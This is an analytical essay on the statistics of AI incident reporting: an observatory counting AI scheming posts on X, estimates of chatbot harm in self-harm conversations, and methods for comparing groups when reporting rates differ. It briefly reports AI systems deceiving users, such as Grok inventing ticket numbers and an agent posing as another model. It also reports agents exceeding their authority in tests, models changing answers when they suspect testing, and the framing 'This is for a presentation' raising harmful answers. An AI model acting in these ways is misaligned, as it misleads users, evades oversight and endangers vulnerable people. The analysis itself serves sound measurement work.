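Since the expected number of reports is the product of exposure, harm rate and reporting probability, its growth is the product of their growth. Writing $G$ for the factor by which each quantity grew,

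$$4.9 = G_{\text{exposure}}\times G_{\text{harm rate}}\times G_{\text{reporting}}$$

The reporting probability here covers every step from a user noticing the behaviour to the model scoring the post a 5. If people used AI agents 4.9 times as much by the end of the study, that alone would be enough to explain the increase in the count.

The researchers use the two slower-growing series as baselines, though neither measures the harm rate. Negative posts about AI are mainly evidence about the reporting probability, because they reflect how readily people on X complain about AI. Their modest growth suggests that a general increase in complaints explains little of the rise. Screened posts are evidence about exposure and reporting together, since wider use and greater willingness to post would both increase them.

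Dividing the growth in incidents by the growth in screened posts leaves a factor of 2.9. To see what that factor contains, suppose that all the incidents involve agents. Let $A$ be the use of agents, $U$ all use of AI, $r$ the reporting probability for an incident, and $q$ the chance that any use of AI leads to a screened post. Then

$$\frac{4.9}{1.7}\approx 2.9 = G\!\left(\frac{A}{U}\right)\times G_{\text{harm rate}}\times G\!\left(\frac{r}{q}\right)$$

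The division removes only the growth that incidents and screened posts have in common. If agents' share of AI use doubled, and the reporting probability for incidents grew 1.45 times as much as the chance of a screened post, the ratio would rise 2.9-fold with no change in the harm rate. Both changes are plausible. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, appeared in November, and developers released several new coding models before the study ended. Coding agents also produce logs that users can easily screenshot, and the scoring requires such evidence.

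False positives are a less likely explanation for the growth. If the model wrongly passed a constant share of screened posts, false incidents would have grown only 1.7-fold. If that share were one in a thousand, and ignoring duplicates, genuine incidents would have risen nearly eightfold, from about 34 to 266.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could come from wider deployment, heavier use or changes in reporting, and that their method cannot reliably track models' propensity to scheme. They still suggest that the data can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling. The data can do this only if the reporting probability stayed constant.

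### Why a significance test cannot separate them

One of the researchers' tests gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹² for the increase in daily incidents, so random variation around a constant average explains the increase very poorly. But the test uses only the counts, and the average count depends only on the product of the three factors.

The researchers' regression makes the difficulty explicit. It models the logarithm of the expected daily count, $\lambda_t$, as a straight line over time. Writing $E_t$, $h_t$ and $r_t$ for exposure, harm rate and reporting probability on day $t$,

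$$\log\lambda_t=\log E_t+\log h_t+\log r_t$$

so if each factor grows at a steady rate, the slope is the sum of three slopes:

$$\beta=\beta_E+\beta_h+\beta_r=0.013 \text{ per day}$$

A slope of 0.013 means growth of about 47% a month. The data fit equally well whether all of that growth comes from exposure or all of it comes from the harm rate. More data would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two growth rates but would not separate them.

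Controlling for the volume of screened and negative posts reduced the slope to 0.008, or about 27% a month. The remaining growth was still significant, but it could come from any of the three factors. To separate them, an analyst would need direct measurements, such as developers' monthly totals of agent sessions.

### The figures for July 2026

The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94% from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its total for the year was 1,664 when it published these figures on 28 August. July appears to be the latest month with a published figure.

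The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports July as a record, but that depends on how the year is divided. The last 32 days of the original study, which ran from February into March, had 319 incidents, or 10.0 a day. July had 9.9 a day and June had 5.3, so July's rate was nearly double June's but almost the same as late winter's. Both comparisons assume that the observatory kept the same search terms, scoring model and cutoff.

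Publicity may have raised the reporting probability in July. Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which funds the observatory, each disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authority during cybersecurity tests, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Users who read about these cases may have been more likely to recognise similar behaviour and post about it. Daily figures would help test this, because the disclosures could not explain an increase that began before 21 July.

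According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to report incidents. The same caution applies to the observatory's finding that a growing proportion of cases involve severe deception or misalignment. Agents may be behaving worse, or users may have stopped posting minor cases once these became familiar.

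Other databases hardly reflect these incidents. Atherton lists 148 additions of all kinds to the AI Incident Database from May to July, fewer than half the number the observatory found on X in July alone. The OECD monitor filed the whole July surge as one incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

### What post-stratification would need

To post-stratify the posts, an analyst would need to know how AI use divides by product, country and occupation, and which group each poster belongs to. The scoring model records the product, but country and occupation are harder to determine because the researchers remove usernames, display names and user IDs to protect privacy. Occupation probably matters a great deal, since most of the people who posted this year's incidents were software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye. Some users, such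 as employees whose companies forbid them to share transcripts, would be missing whatever weights the analyst chose.

The observatory's records also lack posts from people to whom nothing happened, so the records are case-only data, like those in the news-based databases. The 183,420 screened posts cannot stand in for harmless cases, because a model selected them for looking suspicious. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, which is a rate per suspicious post and does not measure how many AI sessions went wrong.

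Suppose the observatory also collected posts about harmless sessions, and that users were $k$ times as likely to post after a harmful session as after a harmless one. If the true harm rate in group $h$ is $\mu_h$, the rate among that group's posts is

$$m_h=\frac{k\,\mu_h}{1+(k-1)\,\mu_h}$$

The following hypothetical example uses $k = 50$.

| Group | Share of sessions | Share of posts | True harm rate | Harm rate among posts |
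|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 20% | 80% | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 20% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

The true overall rate is 0.14%. The raw estimate centres on 11.4%, and post-stratification lowers it to 6.4%, about 46 times the true rate. Post-stratification corrects the overrepresentation of developers, but it can only take a weighted average of the reported rates for developers (13.1%) and non-developers (4.8%), so no choice of weights could bring the estimate below 4.8%.

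Shaffer Shane and colleagues propose extending the search to Reddit and developer platforms such as GitHub. This would find more incidents and perhaps a wider range of users, but it would not add data on harmless sessions, because researchers would still be searching for signs of trouble.

### Investigations inside the companies

AI companies can find incidents that nobody posts. On 26 September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Marcus (2026), relaying the report in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, writes that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that outside researchers were also involved, and quotes Axios's description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

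The companies' total and the observatory's probably measure different things. If the companies had found 30,000 incidents comparable to the observatory's 1,664, at most about one in 18 would have reached the observatory's list. But the companies were still investigating their cases, which may therefore be more comparable to the 183,420 posts the observatory screened than to its credible incidents. Only about one in 205 of those posts scored 5 or more.

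The two counts may also cover different settings. The observatory excludes experiments, whereas Lowenstein Sandler points out that the July and August disclosures all concerned evaluations. If the companies' total includes tests and training runs, the public never saw those incidents and could not have posted them. Parekh reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, which suggests that at least some of the problems arose before release. A "security incident" also need not include an agent that falsely claims to have finished a task, which the observatory may count.

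A developer could make a better comparison by taking a random sample of confirmed incidents from ordinary use and checking how many were posted on X. That share would estimate the probability that an incident is reported there, and the developer's session totals would measure exposure. The sample would leave out incidents that the developer's monitoring had missed, so estimating the harm rate would also require a random audit of sessions.

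### Detecting a behaviour

The case for the observatory is much stronger when the aim is to show that a behaviour occurs. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from experiments, and critics objected that the settings were artificial or the prompts encouraged the behaviour. Posts from ordinary use avoid both problems. For months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user that human reviewers were handling suggested edits to the company's online encyclopedia, inventing ticket numbers and deadlines. No such review system existed or was accessible to Grok. In another case, an agent pretended for seven hours to be a different AI model.

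False reports distort a count much more than they weaken a claim that a behaviour exists. If each report had a 30% chance of being false, about 210 of the 698 incidents would be false. But for a behaviour with five independent reports, the chance that all five were false would be only 0.2%. Copied hoaxes or a repeated mistake by the scoring model would raise that chance, so it helps to check the original evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared chat links more reliable than screenshots, which people can fake.

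Establishing why a system behaved as it did is harder. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that limited ability could explain many of the more severe harms they found. They also advise caution where the main evidence is a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Such cases can still suggest hypotheses for controlled experiments. For example, the researchers found models that wrongly believed they were being tested and adjusted their answers, and suggest studying whether that belief leads to more scheming.

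The method's other advantage is speed. Posts can reveal an incident within minutes, while the European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious one. A sudden increase in posts about one product is worth investigating, even though it may come from a surge in users rather than a faulty update. An investigator with access to the product's logs could find out which.

The observatory can find concealment only when the concealment fails, because a user has to notice the behaviour before posting about it. If AI systems become better at hiding what they do, the reporting probability will fall, and the number of incidents reported on X could decline even as the true number rises.

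## Chatbots and self-harm: incident counts beside usage data

Between 2024 and 2026, news stories described people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot. Wrongful-death lawsuits followed, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Unlike most harms in incident databases, this one has some exposure data, because OpenAI has published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users talk about suicide in a given week. Mengesha and colleagues used that figure to estimate how many conversations in 2024 and in 2025 included a harmful answer from a chatbot. Their estimates were in the millions, while the incident databases held a handful of cases.

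### The question and the grades of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues first define who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period they count it. They consider conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these per calendar year the AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The exposure is therefore the number of these conversations, and the harm rate is the share in which the system gives a harmful answer, whether or not anyone dies.

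They grade evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash filings. Tier 2 combines several partial sources. Tier 3 is a plausible range supplied by experts. In Tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. For self-harm, they found no Tier 1 source, so the estimates of both harm and exposure rest on Tier 2 evidence, which they rate as medium confidence.

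### What the databases held

The number of harms recorded in incident databases is a lower bound on the true number. A language model estimated this bound by identifying which incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) matched the question and estimating how many harms each one covered. It found 2 matching incidents in 2024, covering an estimated 2 harms, and 12 in 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

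Both matches from 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers, and three were composite stories, which describe a pattern instead of an event. Two of the composite stories account for almost all of the harm count. One concerned chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms. The other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The language model counted those users as harmed, although they belong in the exposure.

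That statement is presumably also the source of the exposure figure in the main estimate. If so, the two estimates are not independent, and the fact that both show a rise in harm is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the procedure, analysts also should not infer a trend from the database when either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues still cite the rise as consistent in direction with their main estimate.

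When judging which incidents matched a question about chatbots, the language model agreed with human raters slightly better than the raters agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.81 against 0.68). But those figures measure agreement on matching, and the large error here was in the number of harms per incident.

The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a near-tenfold rise. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

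### The estimate from usage data

The main estimate starts from ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Taking 18% of these gives the American users. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to about 60%, scales the figure up to all chatbots. OpenAI's 0.15% then gives the number of people who talk about suicide in a week, and each counts as one conversation. Writing $U$ for ChatGPT's weekly users, $s$ for its traffic share and $q$ for the share of answers that are undesired, the weekly exposure $E$ and harm $H$ are

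$$E=\frac{0.18\,U}{s}\times 0.0015\qquad\qquad H=E\times q$$

For January 2024, this gives about 34 million American users and 50,000 conversations a week about suicide. If $q$ is 60%, that means 30,000 harmful answers a week.

The values of $q$ come from OpenAI's tests of successive versions of ChatGPT's default model. Mengesha and colleagues used 60% through July 2025; 20% for August and September, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o; and 8% from October, after an update to GPT-5. The table reconstructs their calculation, using linear interpolation between known user numbers.

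| Period | Average weekly US users | Conversations about suicide or self-harm | Undesired answers | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 54 million | 4.2 million | 60% | 2.5 million |
| January–July 2025 | 123 million | 5.6 million | 60% | 3.36 million |
| August–September 2025 | 191 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.50 million |
| October–December 2025 | 228 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.36 million |
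| All of 2025 | 161 million | 12.5 million | 34% | 4.2 million |

Mengesha and colleagues report rounded totals of 4 million conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them harmful, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them harmful. Harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7, while total conversations grew by a factor of 3.

### How far the harm rate fell

The paper prints the change in the harm rate as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3 divided by 1.7 is about 1.8. The division should run the other way, and the totals give

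$$\frac{4/12}{2.4/4}=\frac{0.333}{0.600}\approx 0.56$$

so the estimated harm rate fell by about 44%, from 60% to 33%. More people were exposed and each conversation was less likely to go wrong, a combination that Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating".

Most of the inputs have no effect on this result. The American share and the 0.15% figure multiply harm and exposure equally, so they cancel when one is divided by the other. This leaves an average of the values of $q$, weighted by monthly chatbot use. The 44% fall therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results for three versions of its model. User numbers matter only because they determine how much of 2025's use came after the August change.

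Annual totals also don't show the fall in harmful conversations during the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, these conversations peaked at about 655,000 in July and dropped to about 126,000 in December, slightly below the 133,000 of January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that growth in use outpaced the improvement in answers. That is true when 2024 and 2025 are compared as whole years, but their own inputs imply that by the end of 2025 the improvement had outpaced the growth. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

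### How certain is "mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues express the uncertainty in each total as a factor. A factor of 2 means that the 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. They roughly judged these factors to be 2 for both harm totals and 1.5 for both exposure totals. They then simulated all four totals many times and sorted each draw into a category. The resulting weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating, where escalating means that the harm rate rises while exposure rises or holds steady.

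These weights are not ordinary probabilities. With the same factors, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and changes by less than about 5% in the rest. The method then subtracts the share of draws with a rise from the share with a fall, caps the combined weight of the classified categories at the result, about 69%, and labels the remainder unclassifiable. The 95% interval for the change in the harm rate runs from a fall of 82% to a rise of 73%.

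Drawing harm and exposure independently also produces impossible results. In about a tenth of the draws for 2024, harmful conversations outnumber all conversations about self-harm, even though they are a subset of them. It would be simpler to put the uncertainty on $q$, since errors in the number of users cancel.

The choice of factors matters a great deal. Mengesha and colleagues found almost the same improvement for crashes involving self-driving cars in the United States, from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, but the weight on mitigating was 91%. It was that high because the harm totals came from mandatory federal reports and they gave those totals a factor of only 1.1.

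### Deliberately hard conversations

The estimate therefore depends on $q$, but the tests behind $q$ were not designed to estimate a harm rate. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that OpenAI selected test conversations that were highly likely to draw undesired answers, and warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". An answer also counts as undesired if it falls short of OpenAI's guidelines in some respect, even if it neither encouraged self-harm nor failed to discourage it.

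If hard conversations exaggerate every model's failures by the same factor, the trend is still right even though the totals are wrong. Data from the last months of 2025 give this some support. On more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders found 77% of the earlier GPT-5's answers compliant and 91% of the updated model's, so undesired answers fell from 23% to 9%, or by about 61%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real use.

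The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 accounts for most of the fall, but it has less support. Clinicians who graded 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The estimate assumes a fall from 60% to 8%, which is a cut of 87%. If the updated model's share was 8%, a 52% cut would put GPT-4o's at only about 17%. The clinicians and the automated graders may have judged different conversations, so 17% is no better established than 60%, but the estimate depends heavily on which figure is used. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

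| Assumption changed | Harmful conversations, 2024 | Harmful conversations, 2025 | Change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million | 4.2 million | −44% |
| All undesired shares are a tenth as large | 0.25 million | 0.42 million | −44% |
| Undesired share before August 2025 is 17% | 0.7 million | 1.8 million | −15% |
| Other companies' chatbots stay at 60% throughout | 2.5 million | 5.4 million | −28% |
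| Half as many users talk about suicide in 2024 | 1.3 million | 4.2 million | −44% |

Using the 17% figure with the same uncertainty factors lowers the weight on "mitigating" from 59% to about 13% and raises the weight on "unclassifiable" to about 79%. If that figure were below about 12%, the harm rate would have risen. The estimate also has to use GPT-4o's score for the models that preceded it in early 2024, for which OpenAI published no comparable results.

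Clinicians also disagree about what a good answer is. OpenAI reports that they reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses, which means they disagreed on 23% to 29%. The undesired share of 8% is much smaller than that, so a different panel might have produced a noticeably different figure.

OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the rates of undesired answers before and after the update, which it must have estimated to calculate a 65% reduction in real use. Those two rates would replace the test scores for the last five months of 2025.

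### One company for all

The estimate also applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. In post-stratification terms, each company is a group, and only one group has data. By late 2025 the other companies had more than a third of the traffic. Mengesha and colleagues note that as of May 2026 Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest service. They also point out that treating users of all ages alike could hide a problem among teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent cases and use companion chatbots heavily.

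Tests that put the same questions to several models suggest that companies differ in how often their models give harmful answers. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on a published set of prompts about suicide and self-harm. The share of harmful answers was 8% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about 13% for the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and 0.4% for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Among OpenAI's models, it was 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2, so they did not improve steadily from one version to the next on this test.

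The levels again depended on the wording. When the researchers added the phrase "This is for a presentation", Kimi K2's share rose from 13% to 58%, while Gemini's barely moved. They also tested the models directly, without the safeguards that a consumer product may add. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the comparison with Ash needs independent confirmation. That conflict of interest is less likely to explain the spread among the other six models.

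### An audit of real conversations

In the same study, Stamatis and colleagues also checked ordinary conversations, a step missing from the ChatGPT estimate. They took 20,000 random conversations with Ash, and a language model flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 involved suicide or self-harm. In 77 of those 80, the user had received crisis resources such as a helpline number. The three conversations without such resources all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent.

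Because the language model might have missed cases, clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from the full 20,000. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and the users in all six received crisis resources. When a random sample of $n$ conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so the researchers report an upper bound of 0.5%.

That bound is a share of all conversations, whereas the estimate for ChatGPT is a share of conversations about self-harm. Only six of the 600 conversations were about self-harm, and zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The larger sample gives a better guess. If 1% of its 20,000 conversations concerned suicide or self-harm, there were about 200, and the three known failures give a rate of 1.5%. This is far below 33% or 60%, but the rate includes only missing crisis resources,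 and people who choose a mental-health app may write differently from people who use ChatGPT.

### What the 0.15% figure measures

The exposure total matters for planning crisis services, even though it drops out of the harm rate. According to OpenAI, 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million weekly users, that is about 1.3 million people a week. This measure covers less than the question Mengesha and colleagues asked, because it leaves out self-harm without suicidal intent and vaguer suicidal thoughts. It also counts each person once, even if they have several such conversations in a week.

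OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate that may change materially, because rare events are hard to detect. Suppose its detector catches 90% of genuine cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If the detector flags 0.15% of users, the true share $p$ satisfies

$$0.0015=0.9\,p+0.001\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p\approx 0.06\%$. Two thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI published neither error rate with the figure, so readers cannot make this correction themselves.

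Scaling ChatGPT's user count up to all chatbots probably inflates the total further, because people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini are counted twice. The calculation gives 243 million weekly American users in December 2025, almost as many as the 249 million American adults who use the internet, according to the same paper. If using several chatbots became more common, the estimated threefold growth in exposure is also too high.

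Assuming a fixed American share of users has a similar effect. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base. If Americans made up 25% of users in 2024 and 18% in 2025, exposure would have grown 2.1-fold instead of threefold.

Newer provider figures would help, but few have appeared. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but does not update the 0.15% figure. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

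### User feedback beside a random sample

Companies also hold their own convenience sample, the conversations that users choose to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied both rated and randomly sampled conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. This is a different harm from self-harm, but the study shows how much ratings can reveal.

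The random sample contained 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Sampling error is small in a sample this large, so it matters less than mistakes by the language models that classified the conversations. The initial screen alone discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any kind.

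Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers warn that rated conversations may overrepresent problems, and that the kind of user who gives ratings may have changed.

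A shift in topics may explain part of the increase, but not all of it. In the random sample, moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Risky topics became more common among the rated conversations, but the rate also rose within those topics.

The ratings could be post-stratified by topic, at least for December 2025, because they include harmless conversations and the random sample gives each topic's share of all use. Selection bias within each topic would remain. Sharma and colleagues describe one way it could grow: as models improve, fewer users submit ratings to complain that Claude failed at a simple task. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 4,950 are complaints about simple failures. If those complaints halve, the disempowering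 share of rated conversations rises from 1% to 1.33%, even though Claude disempowers no more users than before.

Anthropic could measure this bias by comparing the two rates within each topic for the same week, because the ratings extend into the quarter in which it took its random sample. Applying the result to earlier months would require the bias to have stayed constant, which is the assumption in doubt.

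Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that relied on complaints would therefore find harms that users recognise but miss many others. In the Ash audit, one of the three users who received no crisis resources left positive feedback, saying that the urge to self-harm had passed.

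### Dividing incident counts by usage

When no provider publishes a harm rate, an analyst can still divide incidents by a measure of use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does this for the most advanced AI systems in general. It combines several series into an incident index and several others into a usage index, then plots the ratio of the two. It tests the result by recalculating the ratio without one or two of the series. This can show whether a single database drives the trend, but it cannot detect a bias that all the series share, such as one caused by growing press interest.

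Whether the incident rate rises or falls can depend on the usage measure. ChatGPT's weekly users grew 2.8-fold between January and December 2025. According to the same paper, business spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled that year. If incidents had tripled, the rate per user would have risen by about 6%, while the rate per dollar spent would have fallen by at least a quarter.

For self-harm, dividing each database's growth by the threefold growth in exposure gives a usage-adjusted trend to set beside the estimate from usage data.

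| Series | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Growth divided by exposure growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| OECD, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 | 0.56 |

The series still disagree after adjusting for use. The estimated danger per conversation doubled or tripled based on all AIID matches, stayed the same based on individual cases, and nearly halved based on the usage data. If the usage estimate is right, AIID matches per harmful conversation rose 3.6-fold, partly because composite stories and safety tests entered the database. Individual cases rose 1.8-fold on the same measure, from one per 1.2 million harmful conversations to one per 670,000. The number of cases per harmful conversation depends on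 both the probability of reporting and the chance that a bad answer leads to an injury or death serious enough to report.

The individual cases are also too few to contradict the usage estimate. There were two in 2024 and six in 2025. If we treat the threefold growth in exposure as exact, the 95% interval for the change in cases per conversation runs from a fall of about 80% to a tenfold rise.

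## Comparing groups when people report at different rates

An analyst who cannot estimate a harm rate may still want to compare how much harm two groups of users suffer, such as teenagers and adults. This takes less information, because the reporting probability cancels if it is the same in both groups. But groups often report at different rates. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, expect harms to well-resourced, English-speaking people to enter incident databases more often than harms to others.

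Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what an analyst has to assume about reporting for such a comparison to be valid. Their method requires a database in which people report their own experiences with a single system, along with information about who uses that system. They exclude catalogues of one-off events involving many systems, such as the AI Incident Database.

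### Over-representation among reports

Let $P_h$ be group $h$'s share of users and $p_h$ its share of reports. If teenagers are 10% of users but file 20% of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of $p_h/P_h = 2$. Post-stratification would treat this ratio as an error in the sample and cancel it by weighting teenagers' reports by one half. But teenagers may file more reports because they suffer more harm, in which case the weighting would remove evidence of that harm.

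Write $r$ for the probability that a user files a report and $r_h$ for the same probability within group $h$. By Bayes' rule, the group's share of reports is $p_h = P_h r_h/r$, so

$$\frac{p_h}{P_h}=\frac{r_h}{r}$$

Some reports are false. If $t_h$ is the chance that a harmed member of the group reports, $f_h$ the chance that an unharmed member does, and $\mu_h$ the group's harm rate, then $r_h=t_h\mu_h+f_h(1-\mu_h)$. Dividing by $r$ and solving for the harm rate gives

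$$\mu_h=\frac{p_h/P_h-f_h/r}{t_h/r-f_h/r}$$

The ratios $t_h/r$ and $f_h/r$ are the group's relative true and false reporting rates. The formula requires harmed people to report more readily than unharmed people. In one of the paper's examples, a group has an over-representation of 1.5, a relative true reporting rate of 2 and a relative false reporting rate of 1, so its harm rate is 50%.

For rare harms, this formula is of little practical use. Suppose nobody files a false report and every group reports equally readily. Then $r=t\mu$, where $\mu$ is the overall harm rate, so the relative true reporting rate is $1/\mu$. An analyst would have to know the harm rate already in order to calculate it. (The paper also states that, in this case, a group flagged at an over-representation of $\beta$ must have a harm rate at least $\beta-1$ above some other group's. The formula gives $(\beta-1)\mu$.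 For a harm that affects one user in a thousand and a $\beta$ of 1.5, that is 0.05 percentage points instead of 50.)

Comparing a group with the average is more practical. Define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports per harmed user, $\rho_h=r_h/\mu_h$ in the group and $\rho=r/\mu$ overall. Then

$$\frac{\mu_h}{\mu}=\frac{p_h/P_h}{\rho_h/\rho}$$

If the group's over-representation is at least $\beta$, and it files at most $b$ times as many reports per harmed user as the average, its harm rate is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. For example, if $\beta$ is 1.75 and $b$ is 1.25, the group's harm rate is at least 40% above average.

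False reports can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose harmed users report 20% of the time and unharmed users 0.1% of the time. A group of 100,000 users with a harm rate of 0.1% will file about 20 true reports and 100 false ones. A group of the same size with twice the harm rate will file about 40 true reports and 100 false ones, which is only about 17% more reports in total.

### Equal harm, unequal reporting

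Suppose a chatbot has two groups of 500,000 users each, and 5,000 people in each group suffer harm. In group A, 10% of those harmed report it, and in group B 5% do. There are no false reports.

| Group | Users | Harmed users | Reports | Share of reports | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 67% | 1.33 |
| B | 500,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 33% | 0.67 |

Group A looks a third worse than average, although the two groups suffer equal harm. The error depends on the group's size, because group A's own reports raise the average. If group A made up only a tenth of users, the same twofold difference in reporting would make it over-represented by a factor of 1.82.

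An analyst can turn this calculation around and ask how large a reporting difference would explain an observed gap. Teenagers with 10% of users and 20% of reports file

$$\frac{0.20/0.10}{0.80/0.90}=2.25$$

times as many reports per user as adults. If there are no false reports and harmed teenagers report 2.25 times as readily as harmed adults, the two groups suffer equal harm. If teenagers report at most 1.5 times as readily, they suffer at least 1.5 times as much harm. If they report half as readily, they suffer 4.5 times as much.

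*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests a different measure for incident data, the E-value. For an observed ratio $RR$ between two groups, it equals $RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$, which is 3.9 for a ratio of 2.25. The E-value applies when a hidden trait causes the difference in reporting. Suppose the chatbot's phone app has a more prominent report button than its website. If app use were the whole explanation, and its links to age and to reporting were equally strong, app users would have to be 3.9 times as common among teenagers as in the other group, and 3.9 times as likely as website users to report. Together these would produce only a 2.25-fold difference in reporting between the groups, so an analyst who compared a measured difference in reporting with the E-value would overestimate how secure the finding is.

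### How quickly the test flags a group

Reports arrive one at a time, and someone who checks the totals every day will eventually see an excess that arose by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the analyst looks. For each group, one of these tests tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the group's true share of reports is at most $\beta P_h$. In that case, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $K$ units is at most $1/K$.

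With 29 groups and an overall error limit of 10%, the test flags a group when its gambler's wealth reaches 290 units. Each group whose over-representation does not exceed the threshold has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever being falsely flagged, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%. This guarantee covers only over-representation among reports. In the example of equal harm, a test with a threshold of 1.2 would correctly flag group A as over-represented, after about 320 reports on average if the gambler made the best possible bets.

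Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from an American database that combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health workers. The researchers divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. With a threshold of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With a threshold of 3, it flagged them after 80 and 302 reports, respectively. Later research confirmed that young men were the group at highest risk.

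The speed is impressive, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that case studies from early 2021 could have alerted a database's operator to myocarditis. An operator who instead monitored 1,000 symptoms at once would need to raise the threshold from 290 units to 290,000. The gambler's money tends to grow exponentially when a group really is over-represented, so the higher threshold would roughly double the number of reports needed.

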